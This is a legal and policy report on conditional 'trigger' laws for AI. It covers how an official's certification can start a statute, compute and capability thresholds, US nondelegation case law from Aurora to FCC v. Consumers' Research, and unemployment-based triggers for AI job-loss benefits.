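# Conditional AI laws that take effect when an official certifies an outside event

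## How a law can wait for an official's certification

A conditional law, or trigger law, is a statute whose duties begin only when a stated event occurs or when an official certifies that it has. The United States ended its ban on openly gay, lesbian and bisexual service members this way. Congress passed the repeal in December 2010 and President Obama signed it, but the ban would end only 60 days after the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had certified in writing that the armed forces had prepared for the change and that it was consistent with military readiness. They signed the certification in July 2011, and the ban ended on 20 September. Trigger laws have since attracted interest in AI policy because nobody knows when AI systems will become capable enough to justify the strictest rules.

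The repeal contains most of the parts of such a law. *Enactment* is when a bill becomes law, here December 2010. The *effective date* is when its provisions start to bind, here September 2011. In an ordinary statute, both are calendar dates. The governor of Illinois signed that state's AI safety act on 6 July 2026, and according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and many of its duties follow in 2028. In a conditional law, the effective date depends instead on a *trigger event*, a fact outside the statute. The *certifying official* is the person or body the legislature assigns to find that the event has happened, and the *certification* is the formal written finding.

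Some certifications need no judgement. Certain US unemployment benefits, for example, depend on a state's unemployment rate, so an official only has to read a published number. Lawyers call this a ministerial finding. The 2011 certification, by contrast, required three people to judge military readiness and sign their names to the conclusion.

Two further parts are optional, and the repeal Act had neither. A *backstop date* is a fixed date on which the law starts even if nobody has certified anything. Without one, an official can keep a law dormant indefinitely by never signing. *Expiry* ends a law. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) defines temporary laws as statutes with a clause terminating legal authority on a specified future date. A drafter can also apply expiry to a dormant law, so that it lapses if its condition is still unmet after ten years, rather than staying pending under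 later legislatures.

*Law, the Rule of Law, and Trigger Laws* (Wallace-Wolf, 2026) uses the term "trigger law" only for legislation that depends on some other legal act, typically a court ruling. It separates the trigger from the triggered content, meaning the rules that then apply. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) describes a broader category of laws that adjust themselves to future circumstances by criteria fixed in advance, including tax brackets that rise with inflation. In this report, a conditional law is narrower than Kysar's category and wider than Wallace-Wolf's, since its trigger can be a court ruling, a technical standard or a fact about what a machine can do.

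### Activation, designation and emergency orders

Suppose a government laboratory finds that a new AI model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. A legislature could attach quite different consequences to that finding, and people who argue about "triggers" in AI law often don't have the same ones in mind.

One is *activation*, in which the certification switches on a whole law for everyone it covers. Developers whose models lack the certified capability acquire duties along with the developer whose model has it. Because the official's signature is close to being the last step of legislation, activation raises questions about power and structure: whether the legislature may leave the start of a law to an official at all, whether the official can tell from the wording if the event has happened, and what happens if the official would rather not look. Activation is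 the main subject here.

*Designation* is narrower. The law is already in force, and an official finds that a particular model or company falls under it. A recent US executive order set up a voluntary scheme for the most advanced models and left the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models it covers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Disputes over designation are about whether the model meets the definition, whether its developer had a chance to answer the evidence, and why a rival's similar model was not designated.

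An *emergency order* commands one company to stop or limit a model at once. The proposed Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The official has to be able to use this power quickly for it to work, so the company's hearing may have to come after the order. The main questions are then how good the evidence was when the official issued the order, how long the order lasts and who can lift it.

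Proposals often mix these arrangements. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation that would let the government block models it judged unsafe after independent testing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the outline also included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Both measures would apply to particular models under a law already in force, so neither is activation. A drafter who confuses the arrangements will borrow the wrong safeguards. An individual hearing for each company makes sense before a designation, but it could stall an activation that binds a whole industry, and months of public notice would defeat the purpose of an emergency order.

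### Frontier models and the two kinds of threshold

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. "Most capable" is a poor legal test, so legislators have mostly relied on a *compute threshold*, a stated number of computing operations used to train the model. California, New York and Illinois all set it at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of that figure.

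The training-compute threshold is a proxy for a model's ability and for its developer's money. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, 10^26 operations corresponded to roughly $100 million in training costs when policymakers first proposed the figure in 2023, so any firm above the threshold could afford lawyers. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller firms cross the threshold. Reasoning models also do much of their computing while they work on an answer, which makes training compute a less reliable measure of ability, so a law based on it can miss a capable model.

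A *capability threshold* refers directly to what a model can do. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. To make this more precise, he suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and that the person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field.

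To learn whether a model has crossed such a threshold, someone must run a *capability evaluation*, a test of what the model can do. The ideal test, which nobody can run, would give the model to one group of novices, withhold it from another, and see which group managed to build the weapon. Testers can instead set slow, expensive laboratory tasks that use harmless substitutes, or ask the model questions much easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably not dangerous, but testers learn little if it passes. An official can check a compute threshold against a developer's training records, but must judge evidence of this kind to apply a capability threshold.

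### Why legislatures attach conditions

A legislature that lacks the power to do what it wants can pass a law that takes effect only if the legal obstacle is removed. Several US states passed abortion bans that were to start only if the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion. Those legislators knew exactly which obstacle had to be removed.

With AI, legislators mostly do not know when a law will be needed. Waiting to act until then may fail because, as Kysar explains, Congress's committees, supermajority rules and the president's veto all favour leaving the law as it is, even when circumstances have changed. Congress has often tried to force itself to act with expiring tax laws and automatic spending cuts, and has produced a series of fiscal crises. Kysar prefers laws that adjust without a further vote. But such laws are hard to design, because the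 drafters need their information at the start, and Kysar finds them most promising where a quantitative index exists. Nobody publishes a figure, comparable to the unemployment rate, for whether an AI model can help to build a weapon. The uncertain timing is therefore one of the better reasons for a conditional law, but the lack of an index makes AI one of the harder subjects on which to write one.

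Another reason to delay a rule is cost, since one that starts too early can burden small firms for years before the danger it addresses exists. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes an "automatability trigger", under which an AI rule would begin only once software could do most of the compliance work cheaply. The paper acknowledges that the law would start too late if dangerous abilities arrived before the compliance tools did. The European Commission proposed a related condition in 2025, tying some AI duties to the readiness of technical standards, but EU lawmakers dropped it in 2026.

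A conditional law can also attract political support from people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, because they can still agree on what should happen if it does. The Carnegie Endowment paper presents this as a compromise in which those who expect danger soon also expect real safeguards soon, while the doubters expect to pay for little beyond testing. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, take a similar approach to AI systems that automate AI research. They would set danger thresholds now and push companies away from the riskiest research only if a threshold is exceeded, partly because they are unsure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. This kind of compromise depends on the two sides making opposite forecasts. As the event approaches, one side will realize that its forecast was wrong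 and contest any vague wording in the condition.

### The case against

The main objection is that later lawmakers and voters may no longer want the law. The legal scholar William Aceves, whom Wallace-Wolf quotes, argues that years or decades can pass between adoption and activation, and that the law's "electoral legitimacy becomes more tenuous" over that time.

Wallace-Wolf replies first that any law that phases in over several years, or that depends on a war or an emergency, runs the same risk of losing support before it starts, and that legislators in office at that point can repeal it. Second, support may not decline at all. Many of the states with dormant abortion bans were still hostile to abortion when the Supreme Court ruled. Both points are fair, but repeal is a weaker remedy than it sounds, because the obstacles Kysar describes make it as hard to repeal a law as to pass one in time.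 Wallace-Wolf admits that repeal is not always practicable. A conditional law therefore gives the advantage of inertia to the rule's supporters instead of its opponents, and an expiry date is the obvious way to give some of that advantage back.

Wallace-Wolf also objects that a legislature that withholds its view until the Supreme Court agrees with it avoids the exchange of reasons that lawmaking requires. This objection has little force against a capability threshold, because legislators who require developers to secure any model able to do X have stated their view in full and are waiting on a fact. Wallace-Wolf's argument that legislators reason well only about conditions they know, and so have weak reasoning behind statutes aimed at the far future, applies much better. AI can change so quickly that this problem arises even for statutes aimed two or three years ahead.

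Some critics object instead that making a law conditional is a way to delay it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on policies that preserve options and prepare for a fast reaction later, and that these "are not enough". Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, thinks even Amodei's newer proposals fall short. For anyone who believes the dangerous abilities are already here, a law with an ordinary effective date makes more sense.

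### From company pledges to statutes

Companies introduced the capability threshold to AI policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for a model that passed a set level of ability and committed the company to pause if it could not supply them. Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the approach, gave its general form in the Carnegie Endowment paper a year later: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." By then Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published their own frameworks, and sixteen companies had promised to write one. A group of prominent researchers asked governments for a similar blueprint that would match conditions, such as specific model capabilities, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI, noted at the time that the proposal resembled the companies' approach.

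Karnofsky expected voluntary pledges to become industry standards with outside audits and then, perhaps within two years or so, regulation. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since passed laws, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, name the company frameworks as a foundation for those of California, New York and the EU. The state legislatures adopted the written framework but left out the public trigger. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess risk thresholds and apply safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Whether the law applies depends on compute and revenue, and no official has to certify what a model can do.

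Anthropic weakened its pledges in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause but keeping the safeguards it already had. Anthropic (2026) reports some successes: the policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it put its stricter safeguards into operation in May 2025. But the company found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish.

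The company also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. Another reason, Williams and Freund explain, was that the old policy gave it a motive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post defending the change, one critic objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Responding elsewhere in the discussion to doubt about his consistency, Karnofsky wrote that all his past writing on if-then commitments had looked to policy action for results more than to voluntary action by companies. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

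A statute addresses several of these problems. The company no longer decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and it cannot amend the rule. When one company's model crosses the threshold, the duties start for its competitors on the same day, whereas the original pledges bound a developer only for its own models. This answers the complaint about slowing down alone. The evidence can still be ambiguous, however. An official with the same biology results that Anthropic had in early 2026 would have had no firmer basis for signing a certification, and would have had to defend it in court.

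## When a legislature may let an official's finding start a law

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the courts infer that Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. Lawyers call this the *nondelegation doctrine*. The courts usually uphold conditional laws under this doctrine, even though the official who triggers one can seem to be making law. They reason that Congress legislated when it wrote the duties and chose the event, and that the official only reports whether the event has happened. This reasoning is convincing as long as the official has a real event to report.

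### The federal cases up to 1935

The oldest authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1813 decision in *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States*. In 1809, when Britain and France were interfering with neutral American shipping, Congress banned imports from both countries. The ban lapsed on 1 May 1810, and Congress passed a conditional replacement the same day. If either country withdrew its edicts against neutral shipping before 3 March 1811, the president was to proclaim it. If the other country did not do the same within three months, the old ban would revive against that country alone. President Madison proclaimed on 2 November 1810 that France had withdrawn its edicts. Britain did not withdraw its own, and the ban on British goods revived on 2 February 1811. The Aurora, which had left Liverpool in December, reached New Orleans that February, and officials seized her cargo.

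Joseph Ingersoll, the lawyer for the man claiming the cargo, argued that if a law's revival depended on a proclamation, the proclamation had the force of law. The government's lawyer replied that Congress had merely prescribed what evidence would prove a fact. The Court agreed with the government in little more than a sentence, saying it saw no reason why Congress should not revive the act "either expressly or conditionally". Ingersoll also complained that importers could not have known before 2 February whether the ban would apply, since Britain might still have withdrawn its edicts. He asked the Court to read a delay until 20 May into the law, but it refused. Drafters who want to give people time to prepare after a certification therefore have to write that time into the statute, as Congress did with the 60 days in the 2010 repeal of the ban on openly gay service members.

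This kind of law had already gone wrong once by then. In April 1809, the president relied on an arrangement with a British envoy and proclaimed that Britain had withdrawn its edicts, so the ban stopped applying to British goods. The British government then disavowed the arrangement, and the president had to revoke the proclamation.

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court stretched the idea of a fact much further. The tariff act of 1890 let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides into the country free of duty. But if the president was satisfied that a country exporting these goods taxed American products in a way that "he may deem to be reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend free entry for them. Congress had already set the duties that importers would then pay, such as three cents a pound on coffee. Importers of woollens, silks and laces argued that this clause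 was void and made the whole act void too. The Court upheld the clause. Justice Harlan reviewed almost a century of trade laws that presidents had put into effect or suspended by proclamation, and reasoned that Congress had used its legislative power when it tied the suspension to a "named contingency". He described the president as the "mere agent" of Congress for ascertaining that event. Once the president had ascertained it, he had to act, and he had discretion only over how long the suspension lasted.

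Justice Lamar, joined by Chief Justice Fuller, dissented on this point. Lamar accepted the law in the *Aurora* case because Congress had defined the event that triggered it, but he thought the 1890 act let the president regulate trade according to his own opinion of other countries' tariffs. Lamar had the better reading of the text. Nobody can look up whether a tariff is unreasonable, and Harlan avoided this problem by treating "deemed" as if it meant "found". But Harlan's view won a majority, and federal law has taken a broad view of what counts as a fact ever since.

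In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the fact to be found was a difference in production costs. The Tariff Act of 1922 directed the president to raise or lower a duty, by no more than half, until it equalised the cost of making a product in the United States and in the main competing country. The Tariff Commission had to investigate and hold a hearing first. President Coolidge found that the duty on barium dioxide did not offset the cost difference with Germany and raised it from four cents a pound to six, the most the act allowed. Chief Justice Taft, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, conceded that the difference might be hard to determine exactly, but thought it "perfectly clear and perfectly intelligible" what Congress wanted the president to measure. He wrote that a delegation is lawful if Congress lays down an "intelligible principle" that the official must follow, and this is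 still the federal test. The test suits capability thresholds fairly well, because they too are usually harder to measure than to define.

Taft added that Congress might not know when a law should take effect, because that depends on future conditions, and that "it may leave the determination of such time to the decision of an executive". This is the closest that any sentence in the federal cases comes to describing a conditional AI law. But it was an aside, because the case concerned the size of an import duty, not the starting date of a statute, so a drafter should rely first on *Aurora* and *Field*.

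The government finally lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935). During the Depression, Congress had authorised the president to ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas, and had made violating such a ban a crime. The president chose only whether to bring the prohibition and its penalties into effect. The provision closely resembled a conditional law, but it lacked a condition, because the president did not have to find anything and Congress had not said when a ban would be right. The Court struck it down by eight votes to one. Later in 1935 it struck down another part of the same statute, which let the president approve codes of conduct for whole industries. According to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), these are the only two times the Court has found that a federal statute broke the nondelegation rule.

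### A stricter test, and what the Court has done since

Several justices would like a stricter rule, and its best-known statement is Justice Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). The case concerned a law that required sex offenders to register. Congress had left it to the attorney general to apply the law to people convicted before it passed. According to SCOTUSblog's *Gundy v. United States*, the government won five to three because Justice Kagan read the statute as requiring the attorney general to apply it to those people as soon as feasible. On that reading, Congress had already decided that they must register and left only the practical details open.

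Gorsuch thought Congress had left the attorney general to decide whether those people had to register at all. In place of the loose modern test, he would let Congress delegate in three situations, which SCOTUSblog lists. Congress may set the policy and let the executive fill in details, write a rule whose application depends on facts the executive finds, or give the executive wide discretion where the president already has constitutional power, such as in foreign affairs. When a law depends on fact-finding, Gorsuch would ask whether the official's only job is to find facts, whether the statute names those facts and the criteria for measuring them, and whether Congress made the policy judgements itself. A carefully drafted conditional law can meet all of these demands, and Gorsuch included the *Aurora* statute among his examples of lawful ones.

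In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld charges that the Federal Communications Commission collects from telephone companies to pay for service to poor, rural and other customers, even though the statute sets no numerical cap. The Court kept the intelligible-principle test and declined to adopt a stricter one. Under that test, Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the official's authority, and must give courts and the public enough guidance to tell whether the official has followed them. The majority also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an official's action will "affect the entire national economy" than when it settles a narrow technical point. An activation that binds every frontier developer falls between the two, and gets closer to the first each year.

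Gorsuch dissented again, with Justices Thomas and Alito, but a footnote in his dissent supports conditional laws. He explained the 1928 tariff decision as a case where the duty could move only within numerical limits and only if the president found specific facts, and he cited the "traditional rule" that Congress may make a statute's effect conditional on facts found by the executive. So even the three justices who were readiest to strike down a delegation in 2025 did not object to the basic form. Justice Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, thought that a delegation to an agency whose heads the president cannot freely remove would be much harder to defend, which bears on who should sign the certification.

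A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation concluded that the Court's interest in reviving the nondelegation doctrine was "losing steam". It suggested that the more likely reason was that the justices had found other ways to restrain officials. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Under the *major questions doctrine*, they also presume that Congress has not given the executive power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless a statute clearly says so.

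In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on tariffs imposed under a law with a trigger. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president certain powers over trade once he has declared an emergency. President Trump had declared emergencies over illicit drugs and the trade deficit, and imposed tariffs on most imports. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Court held that the act gives the president no power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government rested its whole case on the words "regulate" and "importation", which "cannot bear such weight", according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of his opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Dreeben (2026) writes in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs* that the justices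 agree that Congress should lead in some areas but disagree about which ones and how to reach that result.

This decision interpreted a statute and did not change the nondelegation test. But it shows why drafters should define what a trigger sets off as carefully as the trigger itself. The tariffs failed because declaring an emergency under the statute did not authorize them, whether or not the emergencies were valid. The 1890 act, by contrast, specified the tariff rates for coffee and tea. An AI law that only lets the secretary "regulate frontier models" after a certification would invite the same dispute, which the legislature could largely avoid by setting out the obligations in full.

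### State constitutions

State courts apply their own constitutions and need not follow any of this. In the nineteenth century they disagreed sharply, mostly over laws that depended on a popular vote. New York's legislature passed a free-schools act in 1849 and asked the state's voters whether it should become law. The voters approved it, but in *Barto v. Himrod* (1853) New York's highest court struck the act down because the "event" it depended on was the voters' decision whether to make it law, and the constitution required legislators to decide that. Twenty years later, in *Locke's Appeal*, Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld a law that let the voters of one Philadelphia ward decide whether anyone could have a licence to sell liquor there. The court said that a legislature cannot delegate the power to make a law but can delegate the power "to determine some fact or state of things" on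 which the law depends, and that to deny this would "stop the wheels of government". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the passage in 1892.

A ward's opinion of liquor is harder to see as a fact than a French edict is. An editor who annotated the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aurora* decision called the state cases "utterly irreconcilable" and suspected that most of the judges had followed their politics. Taft cited the Pennsylvania case with approval in 1928, so federal law follows Pennsylvania's view. The New York objection still matters, even for a law on which nobody votes, because a legislature hasn't really named an event if the trigger is somebody's view of whether the law is a good idea.

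North Dakota's attorney general rejected a proposal on much the same ground in 1995. A federal banking act would allow mergers between banks in different states from 1 June 1997, except in states that had passed a law against them by then. North Dakota's legislators were not ready to choose, but an ordinary bill passed in their 1997 session would not take effect until August, two months late. Their staff therefore drafted a bill for 1995 with one section opting out and another opting in. In 1997 the legislature would pick one by resolution, and the governor would certify the choice.

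The North Dakota Attorney General's *Letter Opinion 95-L-24* (1995) accepted that a legislature may make a law depend on a future event, citing decisions from Kansas and Colorado. But the Kansas court had also required the law to be complete when it passed, and the legislature itself to have decided that the measure was wise. The North Dakota bill did not meet that requirement, because its contingency was the policy choice itself, put off for two years, rather than a fact or condition that anyone could identify in 1995. The legislature could not make that choice later by resolution either, because a resolution is not a law. The same rule is an obstacle for any legislature that wants to keep the certification for itself. An AI bill would have the same defect as the North Dakota bill if it listed a strict regime and a mild one and left a later official to choose which should start.

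In 1982, a Nebraska state senator wanted parts of a tax-distribution bill to become operative only if the state supreme court struck down certain existing statutes. The state's lawyers thought they could defend a law whose *operation* waited for an ascertainable event. But they read this bill as also delaying the *enactment* of the new sections and the amendment of the old ones, and they had serious doubts about it because they thought that might be "one step too far" for the court. They were answering in a hurry and reached no firm conclusion. The distinction is also weaker than it sounds, since the *Aurora* decision upheld the revival of a statute that had already expired. Still, a drafter can avoid the argument without losing anything by enacting every section now and stating that the duties apply from the date of certification, instead of providing that the code "is amended" on that date.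 The lawyers also found that the bill mistakenly relied on the court's clerk to certify that the decision was final, when the clerk issued no such certificate.

Some state courts still limit delegation more strictly than federal courts do. In October 2020, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor proclaim an emergency and then issue orders that were "reasonable" and "necessary". The court found that those two words gave too little guidance for such a broad power with no end date. A conditional law with fixed duties gives an official much less power, but after this ruling a Michigan court might still object to a trigger that used similar words.

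### Three AI clauses

For a drafter, the deciding question in these cases is whether the official is finding a fact or choosing a policy. One way to check is to imagine two honest officials with the same evidence, one eager to regulate AI and the other opposed. They are finding a fact if the statute's wording requires both to give the same answer, and choosing a policy if each can follow the statute faithfully and still reach the answer they already preferred. Federal courts are more lenient than this test, so a clause that fails it may survive there, but one that passes should also satisfy Gorsuch and the stricter states.

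Suppose a law starts when the secretary certifies that a model has done X in test Y. If the statute spells out the task, the test, the passing score and how much human help the model may have, this is about as safe as a trigger can be. It resembles the *Aurora* statute, and the secretary's opinion of AI regulation doesn't affect the result. The clause should oblige the secretary to certify once the result is in, because Harlan's argument in 1892 depended on the president having no choice at that point. An outside laboratory could probably run the test. In *Consumers' Research* the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an objection to the commission's use of a private company to prepare financial projections, which the commission then approved. But if Y means whatever version its private owner publishes next year, the owner can move the threshold, and some state courts object to a legislature adopting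 a private body's future rules in advance. Naming a fixed version avoids this, but the test will become outdated quickly.

A clause that starts the law when the secretary finds that "models pose an unacceptable risk" is harder to judge. It combines a difficult question of fact, how likely a model is to help someone cause a disaster, with a question of policy, how much of that risk the country should accept. The two imaginary officials would disagree on the policy question. A federal court would probably uphold the clause if the rest of the statute specified which harms count and what the secretary must weigh. The Supreme Court accepted "unequal and unreasonable" as a standard in 1892 and has since accepted instructions to act in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates.

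Gorsuch would probably vote against a law that takes effect when an official finds "unacceptable risk" from AI. He argued in a 2025 dissent that such phrases are adequate only where long use has settled their meaning, as with public utility rates, and this one has no such history. A Michigan court might well agree with him. Courts give the president more room on national security, but calling the law a national security measure would help little if most of its duties fell on private developers at home. It would be better for the legislature to decide what is unacceptable, for example by adopting Karnofsky's 10 percent threshold for a novice's chance of producing a weapon. The secretary would then have to estimate a probability, which may be very hard, but would no longer have to decide how much danger is too much.

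The weakest of the three is a law that starts when "the secretary considers it timely", because it gives the secretary no fact to find. As in *Panama Refining*, the legislature has written the rules and let an official decide whether to bring them into force, for any reason or none. Taft's remark about leaving the time to an executive offers the clause some support, but he was writing about a date that depended on "future conditions", and this clause names none. Federal judges also tend to save statutes by interpretation, as Kagan did in *Gundy*, and a judge could perhaps read "timely" as "once compliance is feasible" if the law's stated purposes supported that. Even so, a federal court might well strike the clause down, and a court in a strict state would be more likely to.

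A law that lets a secretary decide when it starts would be considerably more likely to be upheld if it had a backstop date. If the law must start by 1 January 2029 and the secretary may only bring that date forward, the legislature has decided that the law will take effect and lets the secretary choose only when, up to that date. Even then, the law would be safer if it stated what should make the secretary act early.

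## Wording the event that starts the law

Even when a trigger event is a genuine fact, which gives a court little to object to, people can still argue about whether it has happened. The room for argument depends mainly on how much judgement the official must use. Certifying a published number takes the least. Counting other states' laws takes slightly more, because the official has to decide which laws are similar enough to count. A court ruling takes more, because the official has to decide whether it removed the obstacle the legislature had in mind. Technical readiness is harder still, since engineers can disagree for years about whether a standard is fit to use. An AI capability takes the most judgement, because test results may conflict and the official has to weigh them.

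The easiest event to verify isn't always the best choice, since it may have little to do with the problem the law addresses. Congress has learned this even with unemployment, which is well measured.

### A published number

Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits, a federal programme that Congress set up in 1970, offers 13 or 20 more weeks to people who have used those up, but only while unemployment in their state is high. A formula determines when the programme starts and stops, and a drafter can copy much from it.

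The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) describes the triggers for Extended Benefits. Every state must use one based on the *insured unemployment rate*, the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of workers the system covers. Benefits start if this rate averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years. A state may add a version that requires 6 percent but no comparison with earlier years. It may also add a trigger based on the *total unemployment rate*, the share of the whole labour force that is out of work and looking. That rate must average at least 6.5 percent over three months and be at least 110 percent of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years. If it reaches 8 percent and meets the same 110 percent test, the extra weeks of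 benefits rise from 13 to 20.

Certification under this system is close to clerical work. The head of the state's agency calculates the insured rate each week. The agency head then has ten days to notify the labor secretary whether the indicator is on, off or unchanged, and to certify that the findings follow the rules. The federal department calculates the total rate itself. It then publishes a notice naming the state and the date. Benefits start in the third week after the week that met the test.

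The Department of Labor's regulation *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016) settles several points that a less experienced drafter would probably miss. Statisticians revise the total unemployment rate after publishing it, so the regulation treats the first release as final. A state that finds a mistake in its own figures has three weeks to correct an indicator. After that, the correct figure counts for later weeks, but the earlier decision stands.

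Rounding can also determine whether a state passes the test. Suppose a state's total rate has risen from 6.2 to 6.8 percent, which is 109.68 percent of the earlier rate. Until April 2011 the department dropped the decimals, so this state would have scored 109 and missed the 110 percent threshold. The department now rounds to the nearest whole percent, so the same state would pass. The statute had not specified a rounding method, although thousands of people could gain or lose 13 weeks of income depending on which one was used.

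When a state no longer meets any of its triggers, the programme switches off about three weeks later. Benefits then end for everyone at once, including people who had weeks left to claim. Each change of status must last at least 13 weeks, to keep the programme from switching on and off too often.

This mechanism works reliably, but the formula has often given poor results. In the recession of the early 1990s the insured rate failed to switch the programme on in many states, so Congress added the total rate as an option in 1992. The comparison with earlier years, meant to limit the programme to places where unemployment was both high and rising, has also caused problems. In a long slump last year's figure is high too, so a state can fail the test while its labour market is still very weak. In 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years.

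The same thing happened during the pandemic. The programme had switched on in every state except South Dakota, but in March 2021 the People's Policy Project complained in *States should activate extended benefit triggers* (2021) that it was already switching off in many states where millions of people still could not find work. Arizona's extra benefits began on 14 June 2020. Its insured unemployment rate was 6.59 percent in the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-41* (2020), from late October, and 4.16 percent in notice No. 2020-49, eight weeks later, by which time the benefits had ended. Arizona's total unemployment rate was still 7.4 percent, easily high enough to keep the benefits going in a state that had adopted the optional trigger.

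The insured rate counts only people who are receiving regular benefits. Those who use up their 26 weeks drop out of the count, so the rate can fall while the people the programme exists to help are still out of work. The official can still read the rate easily, but it no longer tracks the problem, and the same can happen with a compute threshold for AI.

The statistic a law relies on may also never be published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that there is no US unemployment rate for October 2025, because the shutdown stopped the household survey and nobody collected the answers afterwards. A law that required three consecutive months above some level would have been missing a month of data. The Extended Benefits rule instead uses the most recent three months for which the government has published data for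 all states. That wording is better suited to a missing month, although a lawyer could still argue that the three months have to be consecutive.

### Triggers for AI job losses

Several proposals from 2026 would use unemployment figures to start help for people who lose their jobs to AI. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, a Senate Democratic bill that Senator Ron Wyden unveiled in October, sets the most exact threshold. It would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent, as Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

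In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger" for three tiers of response. At about 5 percent, the government would prepare, for example by giving more Americans investment accounts. At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and retraining. The third tier would begin when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks" and could include new taxes and a basic income, though Anthropic is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this tier. Anthropic also criticises the Extended Benefits triggers because they can take effect "late and unevenly", and suggests one automatic trigger for all states.

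These tiers are a planning tool, and turning them into law would take much more drafting. "About 10 percent" needs a named statistic, a set number of months and a rule for rounding. The third tier needs a specific number, because the historical peak could mean the nearly 15 percent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent that economists estimate for 1933. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income, but sets no levels for them.

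*20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI's summary of its April 2026 industrial policy paper, says that cash, training and wage insurance would expand automatically when disruption from AI exceeds "defined thresholds". The summary doesn't define those thresholds, and OpenAI describes the ideas as early and exploratory. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* similarly suggests that tax rates or dividends could respond to indicators such as displacement or labour's share of income. The Senate bill has a figure that an official could apply, Anthropic has rough figures for two of its three tiers, and OpenAI's summary mentions thresholds without giving any figures.

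An official can't determine from any of these numbers whether AI caused the unemployment. The US rate reached 10 percent in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. This hardly matters for income support, since people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need money too. But Anthropic also says that, at the levels of its second tier, it would support rules on companies to manage how fast they displace workers. If the unemployment rate alone triggered those rules, a banking crisis could bring them into force. The drafter could add the words "as a result of AI", but then the official would have to settle a question on which economists may disagree for years, which would move the trigger from the easy end of the ranking to the hard end. I would accept the rate alone for benefits, but I would think much harder before using it to start duties on companies.

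### A count of other states' laws

Legislators sometimes want a rule only if their neighbours adopt it too. A bill before the Maine Legislature in 2015 would have banned motor fuel containing corn-based ethanol, but only once at least ten other states, or states with a combined population of 30 million, had done the same. A minority of the committee proposed requiring bans in three of the other five New England states instead. The state's agriculture commissioner would notify the Revisor of Statutes, the office that maintains the legal code, when enough states had banned the fuel.

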